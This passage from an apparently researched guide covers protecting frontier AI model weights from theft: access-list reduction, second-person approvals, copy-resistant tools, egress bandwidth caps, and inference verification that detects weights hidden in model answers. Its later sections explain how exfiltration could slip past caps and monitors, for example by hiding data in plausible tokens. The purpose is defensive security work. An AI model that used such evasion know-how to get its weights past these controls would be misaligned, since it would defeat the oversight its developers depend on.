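The owner of a single storage system can approve most of the work, with the security team's help on the logs. Removing unused access meets the least resistance because it changes hardly anyone's daily work. The Google employee's objection in the previous section, that nearly every useful measure gets in somebody's way, applies less here than almost anywhere else. The rule is the same for everyone, so nobody has to accuse a colleague, and an engineer can restore a permission in minutes. Some people will mind the loss of status, but they are easier to win over if the senior members of the group give up their own unused access first.

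### What a shorter list is worth

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, and that these chances are independent. All the figures in this example are invented.

Call the yearly chance for one person p. The chance that this person causes no trouble in a year is 1 − p, or 0.999. The chance that none of n people does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one case is

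1 − (1 − p)^n

| People with access | Chance of at least one case in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 50 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% |

Imagine a company where 1,000 people can read the weights and the logs show that 200 of them have done so in the past 90 days. Removing the other 800 cuts the yearly chance from 63 to 18 per cent without affecting anyone's current work. If the remaining 200 then hold access only a quarter of the time, the risk from stolen accounts falls to about what it would be with 50 permanent users, or 4.9 per cent. (This assumes that the thief can't choose the moment. An insider can, so the second saving doesn't apply to insiders.)

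The first cuts may look disappointing. Going from 1,000 people to 500 halves the expected number of cases, from one a year to one every two years, but the chance of at least one case in a given year falls only from 63 to 39 per cent. The chance also grows over time, and even with 50 people it reaches 22 per cent over five years.

In practice, p will change when the list gets shorter. An attacker who learns that only 50 people can read the weights will concentrate on those 50, and RAND notes that even minor criminals can find out where somebody lives and threaten them or their family. In the example, a tenfold rise in p would raise the chance for 50 people to 39 per cent. A roughly twentyfold rise, to 2 per cent each, would cancel the whole benefit of the cut. That seems unlikely for most attackers but conceivable for a state determined to get the model. On the other hand, a company can afford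 to protect 50 people much better than 1,000, and it can keep their names out of the staff directory.

Hidden administrators distort the calculation more, because they make n wrong from the start. If the official list has 50 names and another 200 people can read the files through the storage or permission systems, the true chance is 22 per cent, more than four times the figure calculated from the list. The inventory therefore has to include administrators even when the group cannot reduce their number.

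The assumption of independence also fails in places. A single flaw in the login software might expose every account at once, and a shorter access list would hardly help. A compromised account also doesn't always lead to theft, since the thief still has to get the files out.

RAND's caps for SL3 are in the range of the lower rows. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a connection that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access aggressively, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. We can't tell from the formula who is right, because that depends on p and on how much p rises for the people who keep access. But judging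 by the formula, going from 1,000 people to 200 seems to matter more than anything the experts disagreed about, and a company can do that without resolving their disagreement.

### The National Security Agency after Snowden

In August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's leaks of classified documents, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent". System administrators keep computers running and can often read whatever is on them. Snowden, a contractor, had been one of about 1,000, according to a Reuters article in The Fiscal Times. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander expected the cut to take several years, as a new cloud system took over moving and storing data. The agency had planned the automation before the leaks and was now speeding it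 up, according to Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of Its System Administrators*.

The computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anybody could automate 90 per cent of an administrator's job, or that doing so would improve security. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, and that an agency with as many computers as the NSA would always need thousands of such people.

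The best public evidence on what happened next is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), an audit requested by Congress. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) covered the declassified version. After the leaks, in which a contractor took about 1.5 million documents, the NSA drew up 40 measures against insiders. The auditors examined seven they considered especially important, all concerning privileged access, which gives someone more power over a system than ordinary work requires. They found that the agency had carried out two effectively and two in part.

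In one of the two successes, the NSA counted its system administrators and, while doing so, took privileged access away from users who didn't need it. But reducing the total number of privileged users was one of the three failures. The auditors concluded that the agency "took steps to identify but not to reduce" them, and that the number rose steadily after an initial purge.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General attributed this failure to the NSA's lack of a comprehensive strategy and a plan for carrying it out. It also found that the NSA didn't know how many people had privileged access before the leaks. Officials had relied on a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had by the time of the audit. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed some users' access, apparently without much of a system for choosing them, and made them reapply by e-mail with a justification.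 Other privileged users never had to reapply. Applications continued until September, but the agency's records marked the reduction as complete in July. The NSA used the count from this exercise to report that it had already reduced privileged access, but the auditors thought it should have used the count as the starting point for cuts.

Something similar happened with the staff who were allowed to move data on removable media such as USB sticks. The NSA's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the agency made everyone who wanted permission apply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it couldn't support, and declared a reduction. The number of approved people grew over the next 12 months. A senior official told the auditors that the real aim had been to vet these people, despite the measure's name.

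None of this confirms or refutes the 90 per cent figure, because the government blacked out the headcounts before releasing the audit. Alexander was also talking about system administrators, while the rising number covers everyone with privileged access, so he may have cut the number of administrators while the wider group grew. In its reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said that the urgency after the leaks had forced it to react before it could plan. The auditors accepted that the NSA had reduced some of the risk.

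The number of privileged users at the NSA went up even though the agency had advantages that Shlegeris's ten employees lack, including a director who wanted all 40 measures finished by June 2015. Support from the top may therefore not be enough by itself. But a small group could easily avoid the counting mistakes that the auditors described, by saving a dated list of accounts before removing any and counting again every few months. The auditors also wanted approvers to follow consistent rules based on what the agency's work required. Without such rules, most people who are asked to reapply tend to get their access back, because each gives a plausible reason and the approver gains nothing by refusing. Starting from the logs avoids part of this problem, because the decision then depends much more on what people have done than on what they say they might need.

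### OpenAI's tents

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sharply restricted what its employees could see. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the company had begun to develop projects inside "tents", where only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team. OpenAI developed its o1 model this way in 2024, under the codename Strawberry. The company also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive labs and disconnected parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. Internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, a rule that The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes as a way to keep the weights from leaking.

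OpenAI had started tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model, according to the opening of the *Financial Times* article as reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. US officials had also been warning about industrial espionage, particularly from China. OpenAI denied that any specific incident prompted the changes. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that a spokesperson said only that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy because it wanted to lead the industry.

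Keeping OpenAI's researchers out of one another's projects would not have stopped distillation, if that was the trigger, because a distiller needs only the model's answers, which any customer can collect. Tents do protect against an insider who wants to take code, weights or ideas to a competitor. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's success made preventing all kinds of theft seem more urgent to OpenAI's leaders, and the security team already had plans under way. Something similar seems to have happened after the Hugging Face attack a year later.

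Employees also complained that the restrictions made working across teams harder and slower, and one told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". The same person said that OpenAI later began to give more people access to the particular things they needed. This is roughly the principle of least privilege, and the company might have avoided some of these problems by starting there. But a company that restricts access in a hurry probably doesn't yet know who needs what, which is the main reason to do the inventory first.

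All of this comes from a few unnamed people and OpenAI's statements. The accounts describe restrictions on projects and conversations in some detail but give no figures for how many people could read the weights before or after the change.

### When the walls keep safety staff out

Compartments can also shut out the people whose job is to notice problems. A safety team that can't see into a project has to ask one of the project's own members to check it, and that person may be short of time or reluctant to report a colleague's mistake. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring of new models could hardly have done so without knowing how the tests worked. In an extreme case, a company whose models do most of its research could run its most advanced project with a handful of trusted people, without the rest of the staff knowing what it was building. Its leaders might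 do this because they feared leaks or because they wanted power for themselves, and people outside the project would find it hard to tell which.

Shlegeris's ten worried employees would be especially easy to leave out, because a project manager listing essential people is unlikely to think of them. So a small group that campaigns to restrict access runs a real risk of being the first to lose it.

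The objection is strong against secrecy about projects but much weaker against restrictions on the weight files. Someone who can't copy a model can still know that it exists, read its test results and argue that the company shouldn't release it. OpenAI's tents combined the two kinds of restriction. A small group can separate them by proposing limits on who may read the weight files while leaving everyone's access to documents and discussions unchanged. This gives up some protection for the company's techniques, but those are very hard to contain anyway.

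Safety staff could also have read access to records of what a model has done, such as training logs, evaluation results and transcripts of its work as an agent, and to the current list of people who can reach the weights. This access would not let them steal the model. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it monitored its model Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Such monitoring should produce records that are very useful to a safety team, if the company lets the team read them.

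Whoever runs a project usually decides what it logs, and may log very little. Transcripts and training logs can also reveal how the company builds its models, so people with broad access to them become worth bribing. It helps to agree in advance which records every project must keep, and to let safety staff read them under the same expiring grants as everyone else.

Some safety research can't be done from records alone. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it arrives at its answers, and much of their work requires reading the weights themselves. RAND notes that popular software for this research, and for debugging, gives users full access to the weights and therefore doesn't meet SL3. Until better tools exist, these researchers need to be on the short list, with access that lasts as long as the experiment. They could do part of the work on an older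 model whose theft would matter less.

A rule that removes access after 90 days without use needs an exception for safety researchers who audit models. They may examine a model closely before each release and then not use it for months, so the rule would remove their access along with that of people who had forgotten they had it. The owner can mark the researchers' accounts in advance and give each a quick way to regain access.

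## Requiring a second approval and replacing direct access with tools

Even with a shorter access list, anyone on the list can copy the weights without anyone else's approval. Two-party authorization prevents this by requiring a second authorized person to approve sensitive actions, such as opening the weight files. But someone whose request is approved can still copy the files. Preventing that requires a tool that lets people work with a model without handling its files.

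### From request to record

Suppose a researcher needs to open a snapshot of a model to find out why a test gave strange results. She logs in with a physical security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop, and requests a day of access, naming the snapshot and the task. The system holds her request and notifies the colleagues who may approve it. One of them checks that she works on that model, that the task requires the files themselves, and that a day is reasonable. If he approves, the system gives her access to that one snapshot and removes the access a day later. It records both names, the reason and the times, and it also records refusals.

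The approver uses the stated reason to judge the request, and an investigator can later compare it with what the researcher did. "Debugging" is too vague for either purpose. An approver from the same project can tell whether a task makes sense, but may find it hard to refuse their own manager, so nobody should be able to send a request to someone they supervise.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes almost the same procedure. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) had already recommended two-party control for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying frontier models. It claimed that even young AI companies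 without large resources could set this up, but added that the control depends on many other good security practices.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI built its own system, AccessManager, to give researchers and developers time-limited access.

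Two leading developers consider a second-approval rule compatible with frontier research. Both adopted it as company policy, which a small group can't do, but the group can ask the owner of one storage system to require a second approval there. Its members can offer to be the first people the rule applies to.

### What the second person is worth

In the earlier example, 50 people with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent each gave a combined risk of 4.9 per cent. Now suppose every request needs a second approval, and call the chance that the approver lets a bad request through a. A bad request succeeds only if somebody makes it and the approver accepts it, so p in the formula becomes a × p:

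1 − (1 − a × p)^n

| How often approvers accept a bad request | Chance of at least one success in a year |
|---|---|
| Always | 4.9% |
| 9 times in 10 | 4.4% |
| 1 time in 2 | 2.5% |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 time in 50 | 0.1% |

An approver who might as well toss a coin only halves the risk, which is worth slightly less than cutting the list from 50 people to 20. One who catches nine bad requests in ten reduces it to what it would be if only five people had access. The quality of the review therefore matters much more than the existence of the rule. (These figures are as invented as the earlier ones.)

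A thief whose request is refused may ask another approver. If five approvers each accept one bad request in ten, the chance that at least one of them accepts is 41 per cent, and the yearly risk rises back to 2.0 per cent. A refusal should therefore prevent all other approvers from accepting the request and be reported to the security team.

The value of a also depends on the kind of thief. Someone using a stolen account may not know the project well enough to invent a plausible task. A dishonest researcher can ask for the files she normally uses, for a task she really has to do. Her request looks normal to the approver, so a is close to 1 for her. Malicious software on an honest researcher's laptop could also wait until a request is approved and then use the open session.

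The rule therefore works best against stolen accounts. Anthropic presents it mainly as a way to make the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights. The rule helps to meet Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which does not cover the risk from insiders who can request access.

### Habit, emergencies and administrators

As with renewals of expiring access, approvers get used to saying yes. If each of the 50 people asks once a week, the approvers see 2,600 requests a year. By the example's figures, they can expect one bad request every 20 years, or one in 52,000. An approver who accepts everything will almost always be right, and nobody can tell from the records whether they read the requests.

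The security team can check whether approvers read requests carefully by occasionally submitting one that any attentive approver would refuse. This is similar to the fake phishing messages that security teams already send their own staff under RAND's SL2. Approvers should know in advance that such tests happen. It also helps to give them fewer requests to read. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. A model could similarly flag an access request from someone who has never worked on the project, while a person still makes the decision.

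Emergencies are harder to plan for. If a paid service fails at three in the morning and the approver is asleep, the engineer on duty has to be able to act alone. Google calls its emergency route "breakglass". *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a conference talk by two Google engineers, explains what the company does when parts of its approval system fail. If the approval service is down, an engineer can call the team that runs it or request permission to act alone, with a justification that should probably alert the security staff. If the whole route is down, the engineer can request temporary membership of the groups that have direct access.

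A thief could also use any of these exceptions to get in, and might cause the failure that triggers it. More often, staff will take the emergency route because it is quicker. Czapiński and Wolafka recommend counting how often staff use it when there is no emergency. A small group can keep that count for one system and show it to the owner, who may discover that the normal route is too slow.

Administrators complicate approval as well as the headcount, because they may be able to change the policy or add themselves to the list of approvers. If approvers catch nine in ten bad requests but five of the 50 people can bypass them, the yearly risk is 0.95 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, and those five people account for more than half of it.

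For SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code and calls it critical that nobody can bypass this by using a "force submit" button, opening files directly or exploiting a known flaw. Google applied a similar idea to its own administrators. Its servers can check that a program comes from code that a second person has reviewed, but Czapiński and Wolafka pointed out that an engineer could still roll back to an old, reviewed version with a known security hole. Google's design therefore requires approval for operating the service as well as for changing its code, and the engineers who run the approval system must themselves go through a second approval system.

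Many companies also keep weights on another company's computers, where the cloud provider's staff may have powers that the developer's approval system doesn't cover. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when Anthropic excluded certain insiders from its standard, it can't have meant employees of Amazon or Google. Whether or not that reading is right, a small group can't influence a cloud provider's staff, but it can at least avoid telling colleagues that nobody can open the weights alone.

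Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it still had work to do on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. A company with indifferent leaders will probably have more exceptions and bypasses.

### Working with a model without its files

An evaluator who wants to know how a model answers 5,000 test questions doesn't need the weight files. If a service can run the questions and return the answers, the evaluator never has to request the files, and the approvers have one fewer request to review.

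At SL3, RAND's general rule is that even authorised staff may not read the weights directly. They must go through a copy-resistant interface, which is software that lets them use a model but makes it hard to extract. RAND suggests three kinds and lets the security team reject some or add others.

| Interface | What staff can do | What prevents copying | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Run, evaluate and fine-tune a model through a fixed set of operations | The security team has checked that the operations are hard to abuse | Nobody can do anything the designers didn't foresee |
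| Output-limited environment | Run any code next to the weights | A cap on everything that comes out, such as 1 per cent of the weights' size per year | Large results have to stay inside |
| Isolated network | Anything, on machines with no outside connection | Nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices | It costs more and is hard to extend to many people |

Fine-tuning through reviewed functions is possible because training consists of two repeated operations. In the forward pass, the model turns an input into an output. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the model from the desired change in the output to calculate what would produce it. RAND proposes a function for each operation, with the weights staying on the server throughout. A trusted researcher sends numbers representing the input and gets back the results of the model's last layer. She then sends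 the desired corrections to those results and gets back the matching corrections to her input.

Such a function is easy to design badly. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which a patient user could call until she had all of them. Another example is a function that scores the model using a formula the engineer supplies. An engineer could write a formula whose score reveals the value of one weight, then do the same for the next. RAND therefore wants the security team to certify each function. A small group shouldn't assume that a tool is safe just because it doesn't let users download the weights directly.

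The simplest tool may already exist, because a company that uses its own model internally has servers that accept and return text. A research team can point its evaluation scripts at those servers instead of at a private copy of the weights. The team needs the consent of whoever runs the servers, and can then delete its copy. A fine-tuning service takes far more work, because researchers keep inventing new training methods and each may need a new function.

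These tools also ease the disagreement among RAND's experts about how many people should have access. RAND notes that better interfaces let a company cut that number with much less loss of productivity. OpenAI reports that it lets only authorised staff access unreleased models' parameters through interfaces, limits their rate of use, and monitors them.

### Google's experience with reviewed tools

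The most detailed public account of replacing direct access with tools comes from ordinary computing. Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* describes Zero Touch Prod, a project covering the production systems that run the company's live services. The project requires every change to these systems to be made by automation, checked by software beforehand, or made through an emergency route that leaves a record.

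One of the tools is the Tool Proxy, a program that runs commands on an engineer's behalf. Google's engineers used many different command-line tools, some of which could switch off a server, and adding logs and safeguards to each would have been difficult and expensive. The company put one program in front of them all:

1. The engineer types the usual command with a short addition at the front, which sends it to the proxy.
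2. The proxy logs the request and checks whether the engineer belongs to a group that may run that command.
3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for someone in a second group, such as the team leads, to approve it.
4. The proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

Google also set its servers to refuse administrative commands that didn't come through the proxy, except in emergencies. Without that restriction, privileged users could have bypassed the proxy.

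Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have "prevented or mitigated" about 13 per cent of all the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explained that the company defined which outages counted, read a sample of post-mortems (the reports that engineers write after a failure) and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides give 13 per cent of "all outages in scope", which may be a narrower group than the book's wording suggests. Both versions include outages that would still have happened but done less damage. The figure is Google's own estimate of what its tools could have done, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in outages. The two engineers also said that the savings from avoided outages were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system, but they did not publish the amounts.

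They explained the need for it by applying the arithmetic of the headcount formula to accidents. If each engineer has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance that a team of 14 causes at least one is less than 1.4 per cent. For a company with 100 such teams, or 1,400 engineers, the chance is more than 75 per cent.

### Why an owner might want the tool

Under a rule that forbids direct access, a system's owner puts up with daily inconvenience to prevent a theft that probably wouldn't have happened that year. If the rule does stop a thief, the owner may never know. But outages happen regularly, and the owner's team gets up at night to repair them. Even if the true share of outages that the rule prevents is well below 13 per cent, the owner can see that benefit.

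Czapiński and Wolafka began their talk with ordinary mistakes: a typing error in a cluster's name, a command pasted into the wrong window, and a hasty script that was supposed to delete old data but deleted much more. The last could easily happen on a research cluster, where it might destroy the snapshots of a long training run. A group could offer the cluster's owner a tool that lists exactly what a command will delete and prompts a colleague to confirm. The owner gets protection against accidents, and the company also gets a log and a second approval on a system that holds weights. Shlegeris's critics said anyone who changes a working system has to offer this kind of compensating benefit.

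The group should be open about both purposes. An owner who thinks the tool is only for preventing accidents will reasonably remove the approval step once accidents become rare.

A tool that prevents accidents doesn't necessarily prevent theft. In Google's published example, an administrator may run the approved program with any options, and the proxy returns whatever the program prints. If an approved program could read the weight files, the proxy would pass their contents to the administrator. For systems that hold weights, the list of permitted commands has to be short, and none should be able to return large parts of a file.

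### What the tools and approvals cost

Google describes several difficulties with using a proxy. The proxy needs maintenance, and if it fails, everyone who relies on it loses access, so the company runs several copies. The access policy can contain mistakes, and Google provides templates to reduce them. Because an attacker might take over the proxy, it runs each command with the requesting engineer's permissions and has no special permissions itself. Some engineers wanted to keep connecting directly, and the proxy's designers had to work closely with them. More broadly, Google says that removing direct access takes extensive automation, new safe interfaces and approval systems that keep working when other systems fail.

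That is too much for Shlegeris's ten employees. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that it takes 14 people just to staff a healthy on-call rota for one service, with two on duty at a time. So the group shouldn't run its own approval service. Commercial access systems and code-review tools often include an approval step, which an owner can sometimes switch on without buying anything. The group can write the small program that checks a command before it runs, provided the owner's team agrees to maintain it.

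Requiring a second approval mostly takes up other people's time. If 50 people each make one request a week and an approver spends five minutes on each, reviewing takes about four hours a week. Waiting for approval is worse, especially when the only approver is in another time zone. RAND also recommends that security staff review every sensitive action before it runs, and acknowledges that this may cause a significant delay. At SL3, each full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. A group without leadership's support can't introduce that rule, but the system's owner and a member of the security team could approve copies together.

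In August 2026, OpenAI said that raising the security of its research environments had taken substantial engineering work and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The statement covers many measures, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay came from approvals or restricted tools. But it suggests that the combined burden of security measures can be large, which supports some employees' expectation that security will slow them down.

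Interpretability researchers are among the people these restrictions would hinder most, because their usual software needs full access to the weights. An output-limited environment might suit many of them, since they could keep the bulky data inside and take out only charts and summary figures. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, which is generous for text, since a person can't read more than about 100 bits per second. But someone would have to adapt the software to send out less data, and a researcher who used up the quota by accident might have to wait until the next month. An isolated network would let them keep their existing tools, but it would require a guarded room and separate machines.

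Until a company builds a tool that lets interpretability researchers work without opening the raw weight files, they will need approval to open them. If only the project's own members can approve requests, they can delay an awkward audit by not answering. The owner can prevent this by naming an approver outside the project who understands the research, and by sending that person any request that goes unanswered past a set time limit.

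## Limiting how fast data can leave the cluster

Someone who gets past the access list and the approvals still has to move the files out. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) describes two ways for weights to leave a data centre: physically, for example on a hard drive carried out of the front door, or through the internet connection. An egress limit restricts the second route by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The cap still works if an attacker has taken over the machines inside the network, as long as the attacker doesn't control the equipment that enforces it.

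A cap on uploads could help protect model weights because they are so large, and Greenblatt proposed this defence in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Most work on a model requires sending out very little data by comparison, such as a chart or a table of test results. Ten thousand pages of plain text take up about 30 megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 30,000 times larger. A cap would do little for most other secrets, because an email archive or a company's source code is small enough to be sent out under almost any limit.

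### How a cap works

A working egress limit has five parts:

1. The network team draws a boundary around every machine that stores or loads the weights, and routes all traffic leaving it through a few gateways.
2. The gateways allow connections to a short list of destinations and refuse the rest.
3. They cap the total rate at which data can leave.
4. An alarm goes off well below the cap, when outgoing traffic is unusual for the destination or the time of day.
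5. Anyone with a good reason to send more requests an exception, which a second person reviews and which expires.

If the list of allowed destinations includes a cloud storage service, it also allows a thief's account on that service, so each entry has to name the company's own account. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report mentions a control of this kind, which stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

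The cap also has to apply to the boundary as a whole, because twenty gateways, each limited to 10 megabits per second, can together let out 200 megabits per second.

New models are the main reason for exceptions to the cap. When training finishes, the company has to copy the weights to the servers that answer customers, often in another building, and nobody will wait the nine days this would take under the cap. A reviewer can approve one file for one destination on one night. If staff make these copies every week, somebody will propose a permanent exception, and a thief who finds it can ignore the cap. It's safer to extend the boundary to include those servers.

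### How long a terabyte takes

The time a theft needs is the size of the files divided by the rate:

time = size ÷ rate

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

| Cap on outgoing data | One terabyte | Two terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
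| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 185 days |

Compression shortens the time a theft needs, so the team should do the calculation with the smallest usable version of the model.

Slowing a transfer only helps if someone interrupts it. Suppose a thief starts copying one terabyte at six on a Friday evening, and the security team first checks its alarms at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. With a cap of 100 megabits per second, the copy will have finished on Saturday afternoon, but with a cap of 10 megabits per second, the thief will have only 28 per cent of the data and the team can still cut the connection.

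The same formula gives the highest acceptable cap. If the team needs up to three days to notice and stop a theft, the cap for a one-terabyte model must be below 31 megabits per second.

### Customers use the same connection

A company can't set the cap lower than the traffic it has to send, and on customer-facing servers that includes every answer. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte. That much text averages 93 megabits per second. With a cap at that level, a thief using the whole connection could copy the model out in a day. A commenter estimated that each data centre produces 1 to 10 terabytes of text a day and that a model is 1 to 10 terabytes, and Rinberg largely agreed.

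Another commenter asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. Someone would, so a thief who wants to avoid notice can use only the part of the cap that customers don't. That part can be large, because the cap has to be high enough for the busiest hour. For example, if customers use 93 megabits per second on average and the cap is 200, the thief can use the remaining 107 and copy the weights in about 21 hours, with little disruption to the service.

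Greenblatt had hoped that upload limits could prevent theft of the weights, not just delay it. He reasoned that the text a company's best model generates over its lifetime might be about as large as the model itself, because a company that expected to generate far more would do better to spend the money on training a better model. In that case, the company could cap total uploads at a level too low for the weights to get out. By Rinberg's figures, however, OpenAI sends out a model's worth of text about 180 times in six months, though that text comes from all of its models and Greenblatt was writing only about the best one. Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, gave a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent all theft that doesn't involve getting past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful line of defence even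 without such a guarantee.

Both authors suggest compressing the answers before they leave, so that the cap can be lower. A small model that the company doesn't mind losing runs on both sides of the boundary and predicts each word of the answer, and the inner servers send only the corrections. Rinberg and his co-authors tried this on real chatbot conversations. An ordinary small model reduced the text to 18 per cent of its size, and versions specialised by topic reduced it to about 9 or 10 per cent. With the specialised versions, a theft that would have taken one day would take ten or eleven. They also tested a more extreme method, in which a weaker model generates ten yes-or-no questions and uses a stronger model's replies to correct its own answer, but it worked only some of the time and isn't ready for real customers. Either method would change how the company serves every paying customer,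 which is far more than ten people could ask for.

A research cluster has no customers, so much less data has to leave it than a cluster that serves them. RAND's suggested quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher would allow a hundred researchers to send out 100 gigabytes a month. Even if a thief took over every quota, stealing a terabyte would take ten months. Because it also holds stray copies of the weights, a research cluster is the best place for a small group to start.

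### Anthropic's egress controls

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". It said these limit the rate of outgoing traffic, and that security systems can block a transfer when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic described this control, one of more than 100 in the programme, as more unusual and experimental than those it had copied from other security-conscious organisations.

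Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough, over time, that an attacker would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed, but it didn't claim they were that low yet. Introducing the controls had a more immediate benefit. Staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. A small group could offer the same benefit to a network team that has never had time to map its own traffic.

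In its Risk Report nine months later, Anthropic no longer called the controls preliminary. It wrote that they make large-scale theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and easier to detect. Its description gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how much longer a theft would take.

Anthropic also presented the caps as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought it might need eventually. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap records that by May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some of its customer-facing or internal models in isolated environments soon.

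### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. The volume of traffic would look normal, so the gateway's alarm wouldn't go off. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect this.

Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers are less random than they look. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word), and the server picks one with the help of random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value, the seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed should get almost exactly the same answer, so the company can check for tampering:

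1. The server that talks to customers logs each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server re-runs a random sample of them.
3. It scores how plausible each token is, given the seed.
4. The security team investigates significant differences.

The trusted server can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes considerably less computation than generating it. But its results never match the original perfectly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server may add them in a different order, which occasionally changes which token is chosen. In the researchers' experiments, this noise left about 2 per cent of tokens undetermined.

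A thief could hide data only in choices that pass the check. If k tokens would pass at a given position in an answer, the choice among them can carry at most log₂(k) bits. That is zero bits if only one token passes and three bits if eight do. Adding up these limits across the answer gives the most data it could hide, whatever method the thief uses.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot users. For the largest model, the check cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5 per cent of the original amount. A theft that would take one day without the check would therefore take more than 200 days with it, and by then the stolen model might be obsolete.

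The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in its abstract and 0.01 per cent in its introduction. If the rate applies to each token independently, an innocent answer of 500 tokens would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 0.01 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance at a rate of 1 per cent.

A follow-up suggests that false alarms are a serious problem in practice. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this rule raised an alarm on nearly all innocent traffic and completely missed the simpler of two kinds of attack. (Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left it to each company to decide how to combine the scores, so the rule was the later team's choice.)

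The later team's monitor keeps a running score for the whole stream of answers. The score starts at 1, rises after answers with suspicious differences, falls after normal ones, and triggers an alarm at 200. For innocent traffic, the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 1 in 200 for calibration errors brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. In the tests, the monitor caught every simple attack, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

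The monitor did worse against attackers who knew more about the server. On two of the four models, it caught almost none of them within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think that leaks this slow may be impractical for stealing a whole model, but a thief could still send out small secrets. The company also has to recalibrate the monitor if the server software changes or customers start asking different kinds of questions.

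All of this assumes that the attacker hasn't reached the checking server, can't alter the logs and can't predict which answers the server will re-run. The checking server also needs the weights, so the company has one more copy to protect.

Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both papers, and the company has since built its own prototype. According to the October 2026 update of Anthropic's roadmap, the prototype runs on production systems and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one extremely rare, harmless glitch.

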